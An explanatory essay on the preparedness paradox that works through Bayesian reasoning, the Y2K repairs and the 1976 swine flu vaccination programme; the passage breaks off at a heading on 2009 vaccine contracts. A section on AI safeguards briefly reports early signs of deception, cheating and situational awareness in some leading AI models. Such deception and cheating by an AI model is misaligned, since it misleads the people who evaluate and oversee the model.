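# The preparedness paradox: precautions against harms that never appeared, and what they cost AI safeguards in credibility

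## Why an averted disaster looks like a false alarm

The preparedness paradox is that when preparation prevents a disaster, people tend to conclude that the danger was never serious. Juliette Kayyem, a former official of the US Department of Homeland Security, gave the standard example in NPR's *'The Devil Never Sleeps' makes the case for disaster preparedness* (2022). Engineers repaired computers ahead of the year 2000, nothing happened on 1 January, and people now often describe the effort as an overreaction.

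An averted harm is one that would have occurred if people had not acted to prevent it, while a false alarm is a warning or precaution against a harm that would not have occurred even without action. Telling them apart requires knowing the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the precaution, which nobody can observe. People who judge a past precaution needless may trust the next warning less or oppose paying for the next precaution. This loss of trust and support is the past precaution's credibility cost.

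In the 1980s scientists warned that depletion of the ozone layer would cause skin cancers, and governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that cut the chemicals responsible. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025) reports that a critic has since cited those warnings as an exaggerated prediction of a disaster that did not happen. The post calls this pattern the prophet's paradox: the more people believe a prophet beforehand, the less credit they give afterwards. It adds that success can erode trust and make the next emergency harder to manage. That claim needs its own evidence, since people could misjudge one precaution and still heed the next warning.

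### The term, and two ideas that people confuse with it

The phrase "preparedness paradox" is older than its present meaning. General Omar Bradley used it for a budget dilemma facing military planners. The country needed an army ready for its missions, but paying for one every year could bankrupt it. His remark appears in the record of a July 1949 congressional hearing on a toll crossing of San Francisco Bay. Day and Dennis, a marketing professor and a management consultant, use "the paradox of preparedness" for credible warnings that prompt no action. Their example is a 2015 report that warned New Zealand's companies that a pandemic could disrupt their supply chains. Neither the government nor business made any noticeable change.

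The current meaning of "preparedness paradox" spread in the first weeks of COVID-19. In March 2020, the blog post *The Paradox of Preparation* gathered several versions of the idea, including physician James Hamblin's remark that if shutdowns worked perfectly, they would look like overreactions in retrospect. By 2022, Kayyem was explaining it on the radio as a familiar term among disaster professionals.

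Many people in those years called the preparedness paradox the "prevention paradox", which is the name of a different idea. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described in 1981 how a measure that does a population much good may offer little to each person who takes part. Figures he later used on Down's syndrome show why. Mothers under 30 had a risk of only 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had 78% of all babies and so about half of the affected ones. Mothers of 40 and over had a far higher individual risk but accounted for 13% of affected babies. Any programme that hopes to reach most cases of such a condition therefore has to enlist mostly people who would have been all right anyway. Rose's paradox doesn't require anyone to be mistaken. A driver can know both how little a seat belt is likely to do for her this year and how many lives belts save nationally. The preparedness paradox is a mistake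 about the past, in which people judge that a danger was small when preparation had removed it.

A self-defeating prophecy is a forecast that changes behaviour and so makes itself false. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) calls it the "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote. In a stock example from the philosophical literature of the 1960s, repeated in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026), an economist forecasts a wheat glut and a sharp fall in price. The growers believe the forecast and switch their land to other uses, so the glut never arrives. If everyone understands what the growers did, nobody thinks the economist was foolish, and there is no preparedness paradox. The paradox requires observers who overlook what prevented the harm. It can also arise without a forecast, as when people attack a maintenance budget because nothing has broken lately.

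Maarten Boudry described an example of the preparedness paradox in April 2020, in The Conversation's *A strange paradox*. On 16 March, epidemiologists at Imperial College London had published a model in which an unchecked epidemic killed half a million people in Britain, and even the milder measures then in favour left about 250,000 dead. Within days the government adopted much stricter measures. Neil Ferguson, the lead author, then lowered his forecast, and sceptics announced that he had admitted being wrong. But he had changed the forecast because the policy had changed, and his estimate for an epidemic without controls stayed the same. Boudry grants that the model may have contained errors, but insists that critics of the lockdown must compare its results with the deaths that would have occurred without it, a number that can't be read from the actual death toll.

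### Four explanations for one outcome

When people prepare and nothing happens, at least four explanations are open.

| Explanation | Without preparation | With preparation |
|---|---|---|
| The threat was unreal | No harm | No visible harm |
| The threat was real but smaller than feared | Some harm, less than forecast | No visible harm |
| The preparation worked | Serious harm | No visible harm |
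| Luck: a real threat happened to miss | No harm this time | No visible harm |

The rows differ only in the middle column, which shows what would have happened without preparation. The explanations can also combine. For example, a threat may have been half as large as forecast, and preparation may have dealt with that half.

A precaution that luck made unnecessary can be a false alarm without having been foolish. Kayyem told NPR about an undersea earthquake that struck some years after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. Alarms sounded, people ran for the hills, and no wave came. This was a false alarm by the definition above, but it was also a sensible response to a real hazard. Kayyem counts it as a success because it showed that the warning system would have saved lives.

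Preparation that only limits damage leaves the hazard visible. When a wave hits a seawall, for example, people can see what the wall held back. But preparation that stops the hazard itself also removes the evidence that there was any danger. Marginal Revolution illustrates this with the captain of the Titanic. People blame him for hitting the iceberg, but they would have given him little credit for steering around it.

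### How far "nothing happened" should move a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, gives a sense of scale. Suppose the chance that a threat is real is 50% beforehand. Suppose also that preparation stops 90% of real threats, and that an unreal threat never does harm. People prepare, and nothing happens. The chance that the threat was real is now

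(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.45 / 0.95 ≈ 47%

This evidence moves the estimate by less than three percentage points, which is far too little to justify going from "it might be real" to "it was never real."

Now take a place that faced the same threat and did not prepare, and suppose that an unprepared place escapes a real threat only 10% of the time. If nothing happens there either, the chance drops to

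(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.05 / 0.55 ≈ 9%

The results differ so much because an outcome is informative only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than the other. In the prepared place, the chance of a quiet outcome is 90% if the threat is real and 100% if it isn't, so a quiet outcome is only weak evidence that the threat was unreal. In the unprepared place, the chances are 10% and 100%. Better preparation makes a quiet outcome even less informative. If preparation stopped 99% of real threats, a quiet outcome would lower the estimated probability that the threat was real only from 50% to 49.7%.

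The same numbers also give a rough estimate of how often preparation deserves the credit, assuming it never harms a place that luck would have spared. Of 100 such episodes with preparation, 95 end without harm. In 50 of those the threat was unreal, in 5 it was real but would have missed anyway, and in 40 preparation prevented the harm. An observer who knows only that people prepared and nothing happened should therefore put the chance that preparation averted harm at about 42% and the chance of a false alarm, including real threats that would have missed anyway, at about 58%, and neither figure is high enough to settle the argument.

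Most of the information therefore comes from the comparison group of people, firms or countries that did not take the precaution. If an unprepared place suffers harm, the threat was certainly real under these assumptions, and the chance that preparation saved a prepared neighbour rises to about 89%. Kayyem gives the example of two nuclear plants hit by the tsunami after Japan's 2011 earthquake. Onagawa was closer to the epicentre, but its staff had built and planned for such a disruption and were ready to shut the plant down. Fukushima's staff were not prepared, and the plant melted down. Without Fukushima as a comparison, critics might well have called Onagawa's defences extravagant.

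When a precaution partly fails, even a single harm that gets through proves the threat was real, but a perfect defence never produces that proof. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong forum post *The hidden asymmetry in personal preparedness*, complained that early action seems useful only when it softens a disaster without preventing it.

Comparing prepared and unprepared groups works only if the unprepared faced the same threat and were not protected by other people's precautions, as an unvaccinated family may be when all its neighbours are vaccinated. Sometimes there is no group to compare, as with the Montreal Protocol, which protected the only ozone layer there is. Rose described the same problem in research on the causes of disease. If everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, he argued, studies that compared individuals would lead researchers to call lung cancer a genetic disease.

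### The opposite error

Defenders of a precaution can abuse the paradox too. Anyone can claim that nothing happened because they prepared, including the seller of a useless product. Quiet Babylon's 2011 blog essay *Averting Disaster* illustrates this with an old joke about tiger repellent sold in New York City, in which the absence of tigers supposedly proves that the repellent works.

The calculation above rules this defence out. The quiet outcome lowered the chance that the threat was real from 50% to 47%. As long as unreal threats do no harm, a quiet outcome cannot raise that chance, whatever numbers we choose. In this example, the absence of harm is weak evidence against the danger, so it cannot serve as proof of it. Calling an episode a preparedness paradox also asserts that the preparation worked, and that claim needs separate evidence.

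*Trust is gone AI safety needs individuals*, another LessWrong post, applies the term to AI safety and treats the paradox as almost always a communication problem, partly because the public misjudges how much the experts knew beforehand. Clearer explanation would probably help, but it can't be the whole remedy, because in the example a perfectly informed observer still ends up at 47%. That observer lacks evidence of what would have happened without the precautions, and the authorities may lack it too.

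Whether the threat was real is also a separate question from whether preparing for it was a good decision. Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by how things turned out rather than by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, distinguish it from hindsight bias, in which knowing the result makes people overestimate how likely it was. With outcome bias, people can know the correct probabilities and still rate a decision lower because it ended badly. Baron and Hershey found the bias in students who rated medical decisions, and Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, found it again in a sample of 692. People can misjudge a precaution in the same way when the harm never appears, because they see the expense but not the benefit. Quiet Babylon compares such decisions to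 bets, which can be good even when they lose.

Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision when a judge cannot find out what the decision-maker knew. Over a run of similar decisions, results also show whether the estimated probabilities were right. If an agency has raised twenty alarms and no harm followed any of them in places that ignored them, the public has good reason to doubt its estimates. One quiet year after one expensive precaution gives much less reason for doubt.

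### Safeguards that cannot wait for proof

AI developers and regulators now face this problem because so much of their safety policy consists of precautions. Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the policies for the most advanced models as concentrated on prevention, through capability evaluations, conditions for release and limits on use. A capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. A compute threshold applies a rule to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. A developer can estimate a model's training computation before anyone knows what the finished model can do, but computation is a crude proxy for danger, since a model above the threshold may be harmless and one below it may be dangerous.

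An anticipatory safeguard is a protection that someone builds or requires before anyone has confirmed the dangerous capability it guards against. Examples include a filter that blocks certain biology questions and tighter security around the files that make up a model. A capability evaluation can later provide some of the evidence a comparison group would have provided, because it bears directly on whether the threat was real, without anyone being harmed. But it shows only what the model can do under test. It can't show whether anyone would have used the capability or whether the safeguard stopped them, because that depends on what would have happened without the safeguard.

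Developers cannot always wait for the evaluation, because safeguards take time to build. Suppose a safeguard takes twelve months to build, and the evaluation can confirm the danger only three months before models with that capability are in wide use. A developer who waits for the result must either go nine months without protection or hold back its own model for nine months, which does nothing about its competitors' models. Waiting is safe only when the warning time is at least as long as the building time. *The Paradox of Preparation* quotes Vaughn Tan making the same argument about epidemics, that action in the few days before cases shoot upward will always look disproportionate, and that by the time it looks reasonable it will be too late.

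Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) argues instead that restrictions should stay narrow and address specific, measurable risks, and that hypothetical risks do not justify broad restrictions. The disagreement is largely about timing, because the narrow rule sacrifices little safety and avoids much needless expense when risks are measured early, but leaves people unprotected for months when they are measured late. Hypothetical risks can also become measurable. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several concerns had been only theoretical until that year, and the article lists early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances) in some leading models. Those observations support the people who worried early, and they also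 mean that regulators can now target some rules at behaviour that researchers have observed.

Anyone who acts before a danger is confirmed should expect to be wrong often. If a regulator requires a safeguard against every danger that looks 20% likely, about four in five will be false alarms. The policy may still have been sound if the harm averted in the fifth case outweighed the burden of all five safeguards.

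## The repair of computers before the year 2000

Programmers in the 1960s commonly stored a year as two digits, so 1965 became 65. Storage was very expensive, much of the data sat on punched cards with 80 columns, and few programmers expected their work to survive until the end of the century. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, tells of Mary Bandar of Winona, in the United States, who was 104 in 1992. Her birth year was on record as 88, and taking it from the current year gave

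92 − 88 = 4

when the right answer was 1992 − 1888 = 104. She received an invitation to join a class of four-year-olds. Bandar was unusual in 1992 because her life crossed a century boundary. From 1 January 2000 everyone's would, and so would a great many loans, insurance policies and maintenance schedules.

Software errors normally affect one system at a time. This one, soon known as Y2K, was in a great many unrelated programs and could disrupt them all at once. A backup computer running the same program gave little protection, since it would fail for the same reason. Engineers also worried about embedded systems, the microprocessors built into lifts, alarms, pumps and factory machinery. The British government put the number worldwide at about 7 billion in 1996. Heathrow Airport told Thomas that it would have to close if its lifts failed.

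Programmers had two main ways of repairing a program. They could expand every year to four digits, which also meant converting the stored data and every connected system. The cheaper method, called windowing, left the data unchanged and added a rule, such as treating 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Windowing only postponed the fault, because a program using this rule would read 2020 as 1920.

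The United States spent about $100 billion on the problem, including $8.5 billion by the federal government, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Estimates of worldwide spending range from more than $250 billion in Scientific American to $320 billion from the market research firm International Data Corporation (IDC) and $500 billion from a Newsweek journalist. Thomas gives a range of $300 billion to $500 billion but calls it "not well evidenced". The US Commerce Department noted in November 1999 that part of the spending may only have brought forward investment in hardware and software that firms would have made anyway, so the precaution itself probably cost somewhat less than these figures.

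### What the testers found

The best evidence that computers needed repair comes from organisations that set their clocks forward. Such a test comes close to showing what would have happened at a single site without repairs. In mid-1997 Chrysler shut its Sterling Heights assembly plant and turned the clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system kept anyone from entering or leaving, and the time clocks failed, so the company could not have paid its workers. A Swedish nuclear utility ran a similar test in 1998, and the reactor's computers could not recognise the date and shut the reactor down. A clock test does not show how long the trouble would have lasted. Chrysler might have forced the doors open within an hour and recorded shifts on paper for a week.

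Kraft, the food company, tested 832 of the controllers that run its production machinery. Of these, 83 used dates, and about three of those (4%) would have gone wrong in 2000. Sceptics of the repairs can point out that more than 99% of the controllers were sound. Defenders can reply that Kraft classed all the controllers as critical, because it has to stop a line that it can't monitor and destroy any food that may be undercooked, and that it could not have found the faulty ones without testing.

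Thomas lists more serious discoveries, including a fault that would have disabled Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles and another on BP's oil platforms. BP told Thomas's consultants that the oil platform fault alone justified the whole programme. Thomas led Deloitte's international Y2K practice for several years in the 1990s, so he knew the work first-hand but also had a stake in its reputation.

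Some faults got past the repairers, and the harm they did shows that the threat was real for at least some systems. The worst that Thomas describes was in PathLAN, a computer system that nine British hospitals used to screen pregnancies for Down's syndrome. It had worked perfectly for a decade, but from January 2000 it got the women's dates of birth wrong, and more than 150 women received false results. Some who were at high risk were told that they needed no further tests. The error came to light only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome.

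Repairs caused failures too. A faulty fix stopped the Pentagon from processing any satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. In Manatee County, Florida, 20,000 customers got their water bills a month late after changes meant to prevent date errors. These failures count among the harms of the precaution, though nobody seems to have added them up.

Two months after the date change, the Senate committee concluded that the level of effort had been justified and the spending necessary. It reasoned that testimony and research in 1998 and early 1999 had shown a real threat, with consequences too dire to justify doing less. This reasoning avoids outcome bias because it relies on what was known before the date change. But the committee was judging a campaign it had pushed forward in 35 hearings, and it did not try to find out whether a cheaper programme would have worked as well.

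### The case that most of the money was wasted

John Quiggin, an Australian economist, argued in the press during 1999 that the danger was exaggerated. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he grants that repairs prevented some fairly minor problems but concludes that most of the spending was wasted.

He begins by arguing that programs go wrong constantly, so engineers already add independent safeguards to systems that must not fail. A level-crossing barrier, for example, drops shut when it loses power. Date calculations are notoriously error-prone, so competent designers don't let anything vital depend on them. An embedded device that did depend on the date would have failed the first time it lost power, such as during a battery change, because that resets the clock.

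Quiggin admits that not every designer was competent. He argues that earlier awkward dates, such as leap days, had passed without serious trouble, but Thomas gives a counterexample. On 31 December 1996 the control software at an Australasian aluminium plant subtracted the number of the day, 366, from 366. It got zero where it needed a positive number and shut the plant down, which damaged equipment and held up production. The case also gives Quiggin some support, because staff at a sister plant in Tasmania, which ran the same software, heard about the shutdown in time to take manual control.

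His main evidence is what happened to those who did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. In Eastern Europe, Quiggin writes, governments with more pressing worries almost entirely ignored it. Many small American firms did the same. In February 1999 the Senate committee warned in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* that half of small and medium-sized businesses and over 90% of doctors' offices had not yet addressed the problem.

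Experts had predicted trouble in countries that were behind on repairs. In September 1999 the Los Angeles Times article *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds* reported that the committee was particularly concerned about breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy. Taskforce 2000, a British body, advised travellers to stay out of Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. No such breakdowns occurred, and Umpleby (2001) recalls that people who had been following the subject were "genuinely surprised". Because the forecasts were public and specific, their failure is stronger evidence than a sceptic's hindsight.

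Quiggin's other evidence was available before the deadline. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their accounting programs had to handle the new dates then. The working-paper version of *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) reports that the consultancy Gartner, which had done much to publicise the problem, expected 35% of failures during 1999, 10% on 1 January 2000 and 55% over the rest of that year. On that split, 2000 would bring nearly twice as many failures as 1999. Quiggin knew of no critical system that had failed in 1999, so his best estimate for 2000 was zero critical failures.

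That estimate has a wide margin of error. If the expected number of critical failures in 1999 had been three, there would still have been about a one in twenty chance of seeing none, and the expected number for 2000 would have been between five and six. Lesser failures did occur in 1999, including one in December when card terminals that processed dates four working days ahead began rejecting cards in British shops, and retailers claimed $5 million in lost sales. A quiet 1999 is also weak evidence about the repairs of earlier years, since many of the organisations that got through it had already made them. Even so, a handful of serious failures would fall far short of economic collapse, and by the middle of 1999 the catastrophic forecasts looked much weaker than they had a year before.

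Quiggin concludes that most systems needed only "fix on failure", which means repairing faults when they appear instead of searching for them beforehand. He makes an exception for a few "mission-critical" systems that must respond continuously, such as aircraft navigation.

Fix on failure works when people can see the fault, undo the harm and find someone free to make the repair. When a video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for keeping a film for 100 years, the error was obvious and easy to correct. PathLAN's wrong results looked like right ones, and the women could not get back the tests they had missed. PathLAN also falls outside Quiggin's exception, since a laboratory system can be slow or even stop for a day without disaster. The exception would have to cover systems that can do grave harm unnoticed, as well as those that must never stop.

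### How unprepared were the unprepared?

Defenders of the repairs reply that Italy and the other laggards were not a true comparison group. They say these countries prepared more than outsiders realised, benefited from other people's repairs, relied less on computers, or suffered failures they never reported.

The spending figures partly support this. Thomas quotes IDC data showing that in 1999 the United States spent about $195 on Y2K for every telephone line and Italy spent $97. Telephone lines are a rough measure of how much digital equipment a country had. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which worked under United Nations auspices to help governments share information, gives an index for 50 countries that runs from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. The gap between the United States and Italy was probably much wider over the whole decade, because only $34 billion of the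 $134 billion that IDC estimated for total American spending fell in 1999.

Late starters got more for their money, because automated tools cut the cost of repairing a line of business code from an estimated $1 to $2 in 1996 to a few pennies later. The Senate committee suspected that observers had underestimated how much work countries did in the last two months of 1999. Some organisations set their clocks back, which postponed the problem, while others brought in extra staff for the night of the changeover or ran equipment by hand. A country that looked unprepared in the autumn could therefore be fairly well protected by New Year's Eve.

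An article in The Conversation argues that those who prepared also protected those who did not, because suppliers sent software patches to customers all over the world. Multinational companies also pressed for repairs wherever they had plants. On this view, repairs made by others protected Italy despite its own lack of preparation.

Quiggin argues that borrowed knowledge could not have saved anyone if the danger lay in vast numbers of individual devices that each needed checking. He adds that if borrowing did work, Australia should have borrowed too.

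The first answer leaves out what the early testing achieved. According to the Cooperation Center, nobody knew at the start where in a power plant or telephone exchange the date-sensitive processors might be. Testing found the serious risks in a small number of places, and the late starters did not have to repeat the search. But patches could not repair programs that Italian firms or ministries had written for themselves, so shared work explains only part of why Italy escaped harm.

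His second answer is harder to rebut. A country the size of Australia could perhaps have let others search first and then copied them. But somebody had to go first, and the United States, with about a quarter of the world's computers, had the most to lose by waiting.

Quiggin accepts that lower dependence on computers could explain why very poor countries escaped harm, but calls this explanation absurd for Italy. He adds that if the usual account of the fault was right, countries with older mainframes should have suffered more. This is a fair objection to explaining Italy's escape by its technological backwardness, though a country with fewer links between its systems would also have been less exposed to failures that spread.

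Unreported faults were common. The Senate committee pointed out that neither companies nor countries had any incentive to admit to them, and that 32 countries reported no incidents to the international monitoring website even though reliable news services had found many. The committee's list for Italy includes failures at courthouses in Naples and Venice, a court system in Bari that erased its 1999 data, and trouble in the governments of 20 small towns. In France, malfunctions affected more than 15% of small businesses, while surveys in Britain, which had prepared harder, found failures at about 5% of private firms. Preparation may not explain the difference, because the two figures cover different kinds of firm, and the committee could not verify the incidents or be sure that the date fault had caused them.

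Hidden faults explain why the lists are short, but not why there were no national blackouts or bank collapses, which nobody could have hidden. And if a firm mends a fault so quickly that nobody hears of it, fix on failure has succeeded. Quiggin stresses an admission in the final report of the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, the body that led the American effort. The report cited surveys in which over 70% of companies had Y2K glitches before the date change, almost all without the public noticing.

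### What Italy's good fortune is worth as evidence

The earlier Bayes example assumed that an unprepared place escapes a real threat only 10% of the time, in which case a quiet outcome there cuts the chance that the threat was real from 50% to about 9%. Shared patches undermine that assumption. Let a "real" threat be one that would have done serious harm if nobody anywhere had repaired anything, and suppose that patches let an unprepared country escape such a threat 60% of the time. Italy's quiet new year then lowers the chance that the threat was real only to

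(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.30 / 0.80 ≈ 38%

Counting more quiet countries may not add much evidence. Five that escaped independently would lower the chance to about 7%, but if the same patches protected all five, they provide little more evidence than one. Nobody has measured the rate of escape, and much of the dispute between Quiggin and his critics comes from their different guesses about it.

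The two sides are also partly answering different questions. Italy's experience is good evidence of what would have happened if one more country, say Australia, had done much less while the rest of the world carried on, but poor evidence of what would have happened if everyone had done nothing. Thomas can be right that the worldwide effort averted serious harm, and Quiggin that much of any one country's spending achieved very little.

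Barton, in *Y2K 'hype' cost billions say researchers*, reported IDC's estimate that exaggeration had caused $70 billion of unnecessary cost worldwide, or about 22% of its $320 billion total. Leon Kappelman, an information systems professor who had served on technical committees for the repair effort, told Slate that 80% to 90% of the money was on target, which implies that 10% to 20% was wasted. The two estimates of waste are surprisingly close, and both are far from Quiggin's "most", but neither is much better than an informed guess.

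Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K Readiness Commission, dismissed IDC's complaint by comparing it to regretting a fire insurance premium because the house did not burn down. The comparison is sound up to a point, but a householder can pay too much for insurance even though insurers set premiums from records of thousands of fires. In 1999 nobody had records of past century changes to help them work out a fair price for the repairs.

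### Whether anyone could have cut the spending in time

The forecasts were most clearly wrong about embedded chips. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts projected that 2% to 3% of them would fail. After tests in the last quarter of 1999, the expected rate was 0.001%, according to the Senate committee, at least 2,000 times lower. As a rough illustration, for the British count of 7 billion embedded systems, the earlier rate meant at least 140 million failures and the later one about 70,000. Many of these failures would have been harmless. The Cooperation Center observed that a Y2K "failure" in equipment with embedded processors often produced wrong management information without interrupting service, and that people too rarely asked what a failure would do.

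By the time those test results arrived, little money could still be saved. By IDC's figures, about three-quarters of American spending came before 1999. In the final weeks, an official who believed the new rate could have cancelled some standby crews and stockpiles, but could not have recovered the cost of the inventories and replacements.

The information could probably have come sooner, though. An essay in The New York Review of Books explained before the date change that the chips in video recorders and coffee makers have no access to the date, and that those in cars usually count days or hours of running. Three of Kraft's 832 controllers were faulty, about 0.4%, which was already well below the official projection. If governments had paid for tests on random samples of common devices in 1997 or 1998, organisations might have dropped much of the search for embedded faults and concentrated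 on financial and administrative software.

The case for early repair is stronger for financial and business software. The Cooperation Center was certain that many of these systems would have stopped completely if nobody had repaired them. Quiggin thinks that by mid-1999 the evidence decisively favored fixing systems only when they failed. That seems right for embedded chips and as a response to predictions of general collapse, but it is much less clear for large payroll and benefit systems.

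### Lopsided blame

Few people inside organisations argued for doing less, and Quiggin thinks their incentives explain why. A manager who recommended fix on failure would get little thanks for the savings and all the blame for any breakdown that looked like a date fault. One who recommended checking everything ran almost no risk, because if nothing went wrong, people could credit the checking. The threat of lawsuits made it even riskier to recommend doing less. Jurors could easily understand the fault, and Quiggin thought a firm was virtually certain to lose in court if it knowingly left the fault in place and then had a breakdown. Sceptics therefore took a personal risk for a benefit that would go to society as a whole.

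People who worked on the repairs describe the same pressures. Umpleby reports that the manager of a large British project expected the effects to be small, but kept this from his superiors when they became alarmed because he needed their commitment to get changes made. Thomas recalls that by 1997 most audit firms were telling clients to have their critical systems certified. Some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, he says, so customers had to buy replacements. His account is strong evidence of waste because he thinks the programme as a whole was a major success.

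Lawsuits cannot be the whole explanation. Quiggin uses them to help explain why, in his view, only the English-speaking countries mounted a large official response. But Sweden ranked first in the Cooperation Center's spending index, and Slate notes that Denmark and the Netherlands spent about as much per head as the United States. Congress had also tried to reduce the fear of litigation. A law passed in October 1998 protected companies that shared information in good faith, and another in July 1999 was aimed at frivolous suits but came too late to change most firms' plans.

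After the date change, nobody held those who had overspent to account, and Quiggin takes this as proof that they had judged their risks correctly. People who had done necessary work also got no credit for it. John Koskinen, who chaired the President's Council, told American RadioWorks in *Separating Hype from Reality* that the only way to be a hero would have been "for half the world to stop" and then somehow to get it going again.

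No one properly worked out what the money had bought. Australia's official report on an estimated A$12 billion of public and private spending was 17 pages long and did not weigh costs against benefits. The President's Council in the United States wrote about 30 pages, mostly on its own activities. Almost ten years later, Slate found that no public or private body had gone back to examine whether the American money was well spent, and suggested that embarrassment might be the reason.

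A useful study would not have been especially difficult. Researchers could have compared small firms in one country that had repaired their systems with those that had not, recording what failed and how much it cost to fix. But the organisations best placed to arrange this were already closing. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, and the Cooperation Center planned to close the next day. Quiggin, whose proposed reforms include routine evaluation after the event, blames the absence of such a study on a shared lack of interest in examining a policy that almost everyone had supported.

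### How opinion settled

In a survey of 1,750 computer professionals and consumers after the date change, 63% said that Y2K had been mostly hype. Quiggin examined 160 news stories from October 2003 that mentioned Y2K. More than 100 treated it as either an example of unfounded fear or the cause of a boom and slump in equipment sales, while a smaller number described the preparations as good practice for real emergencies such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. Twenty years after the date change, a Newsday commentary observed that people remembered Y2K, if at all, as something of a joke.

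Most of the people who did the repairs never accepted that they were unnecessary. Koskinen testified in early 2000 that he knew of no one working on Y2K who doubted that they had avoided a major risk of systemic failure. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who have spent years on a repair are not well placed to say that it was unnecessary. But the public had even less evidence to judge by, since it saw only the expense and an uneventful New Year's Eve.

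According to the article in The Conversation, climate change deniers and opponents of vaccination now cite Y2K as proof that experts should not be trusted. Thomas has noticed this too. If such arguments persuade people, the episode has damaged experts' credibility, but neither writer offers evidence that Y2K reduced anyone's support for a later precaution.

Twenty-five years after the date change, Quiggin wrote in *Y2K* that "no one much has changed their mind". The repairers still considered their work a great success, the sceptics still pointed to the lack of any serious evaluation, and the public was confused. When programmers objected in the comments, he agreed that the repairs had been important and successful for large organisations whose critical systems relied on correct dates. During the repair effort, he was on the board of a government body that mainly published reports and working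 papers, and the precautions recommended there included checking the microwave ovens.

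## Influenza vaccines bought for the pandemics feared in 1976 and 2009

A vaccine against a new strain of influenza takes four to six months to make, so a government that wants it in time has to order it before anyone knows how dangerous the strain is. In 1976 the United States vaccinated 45 million people against a pandemic that never came. In 2009 France, Britain and Germany ordered more than 200 million doses against a pandemic that killed far fewer Europeans than their governments had feared.

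### The American programme of 1976

In January and February 1976, influenza spread among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. Harvey Fineberg, a physician who later studied the episode, told WNYC Studios that one soldier left his sickbed for a forced march, collapsed and died. The Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, found that some of the recruits had a swine influenza virus like the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which killed 1% to 2% of the world's population. Blood tests showed that the virus had spread from person to person and infected more than 200 recruits. *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, a memoir by the then director of the national institute for infectious diseases, describes the illness as mild apart from one or two deaths.

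Sencer, who was director of the CDC, and Millar, who ran the vaccination programme, describe what followed in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). On 10 March the government's advisory committee on vaccines noted that people under 50 had no antibodies to the virus, and that for once there was time to make a vaccine before the next influenza season. It recommended vaccinating the population, though one member wanted to stockpile the vaccine instead.

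Manufacturers needed a quick decision. They grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished the next season's supply. If they slaughtered the roosters, as they usually did at that point, they could not start again for several months. In a memo to the health secretary, the CDC set out four options and recommended buying enough vaccine for everyone, reasoning that the government could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths. President Gerald Ford announced the programme alongside Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the polio vaccines.

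The vaccination programme's budget was $137 million. Newspapers reported $1.9 billion, the total of the spending bill that contained it, and Sencer and Millar say the public continued to believe the larger figure. The manufacturers then refused to release the vaccine until the government agreed to cover claims for side effects, which suggested to many people that something was wrong with it. Vaccination began in the autumn, and doctors soon reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis, among people who had been vaccinated. Later estimates put the risk at roughly one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 cases. On 16 December, with still no sign that the virus was spreading, officials suspended the programme. In February 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer.

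The programme was a false alarm in the strict sense. The virus did not spread beyond Fort Dix in the roughly eight months before the first injections, so the vaccine cannot have stopped it. It also did not spread that winter among the more than 150 million Americans who were never vaccinated, an unusually good comparison group.

That does not settle whether the decision was bad. Califano commissioned a study from Fineberg and the political scientist Richard Neustadt. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) concluded that officials had committed themselves to more than they needed to, too early. In March, officials decided both to make the vaccine and to give it. Production was urgent because of the eggs, but no doses would be ready for months, so officials could have ordered the vaccine, prepared the clinics, and decided in September whether to open them. By then they would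 have known that winter in the southern hemisphere had passed without an outbreak.

Sencer and Millar reply that the disease would have spread faster than anyone could organise vaccination. The programme's pace partly supports them. It reached 45 million people in ten weeks, and at that rate it would have needed almost a year to reach all of the roughly 218 million Americans. Waiting for a second outbreak could therefore have left most people unprotected. This is a reason not to delay long after the vaccine was ready, but it does not explain why officials had to decide in March. Sencer and Millar accept that the decision to begin vaccinating based on the Fort Dix outbreak deserves serious debate.

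*Reflections*, the closing chapter of Neustadt and Fineberg's study, discusses a recommendation from Congress's auditors that a department starting a programme on thin scientific evidence should decide in advance when it will formally reconsider it. A programme that the president had launched on television was especially hard to reconsider.

### How the 2009 contracts worked

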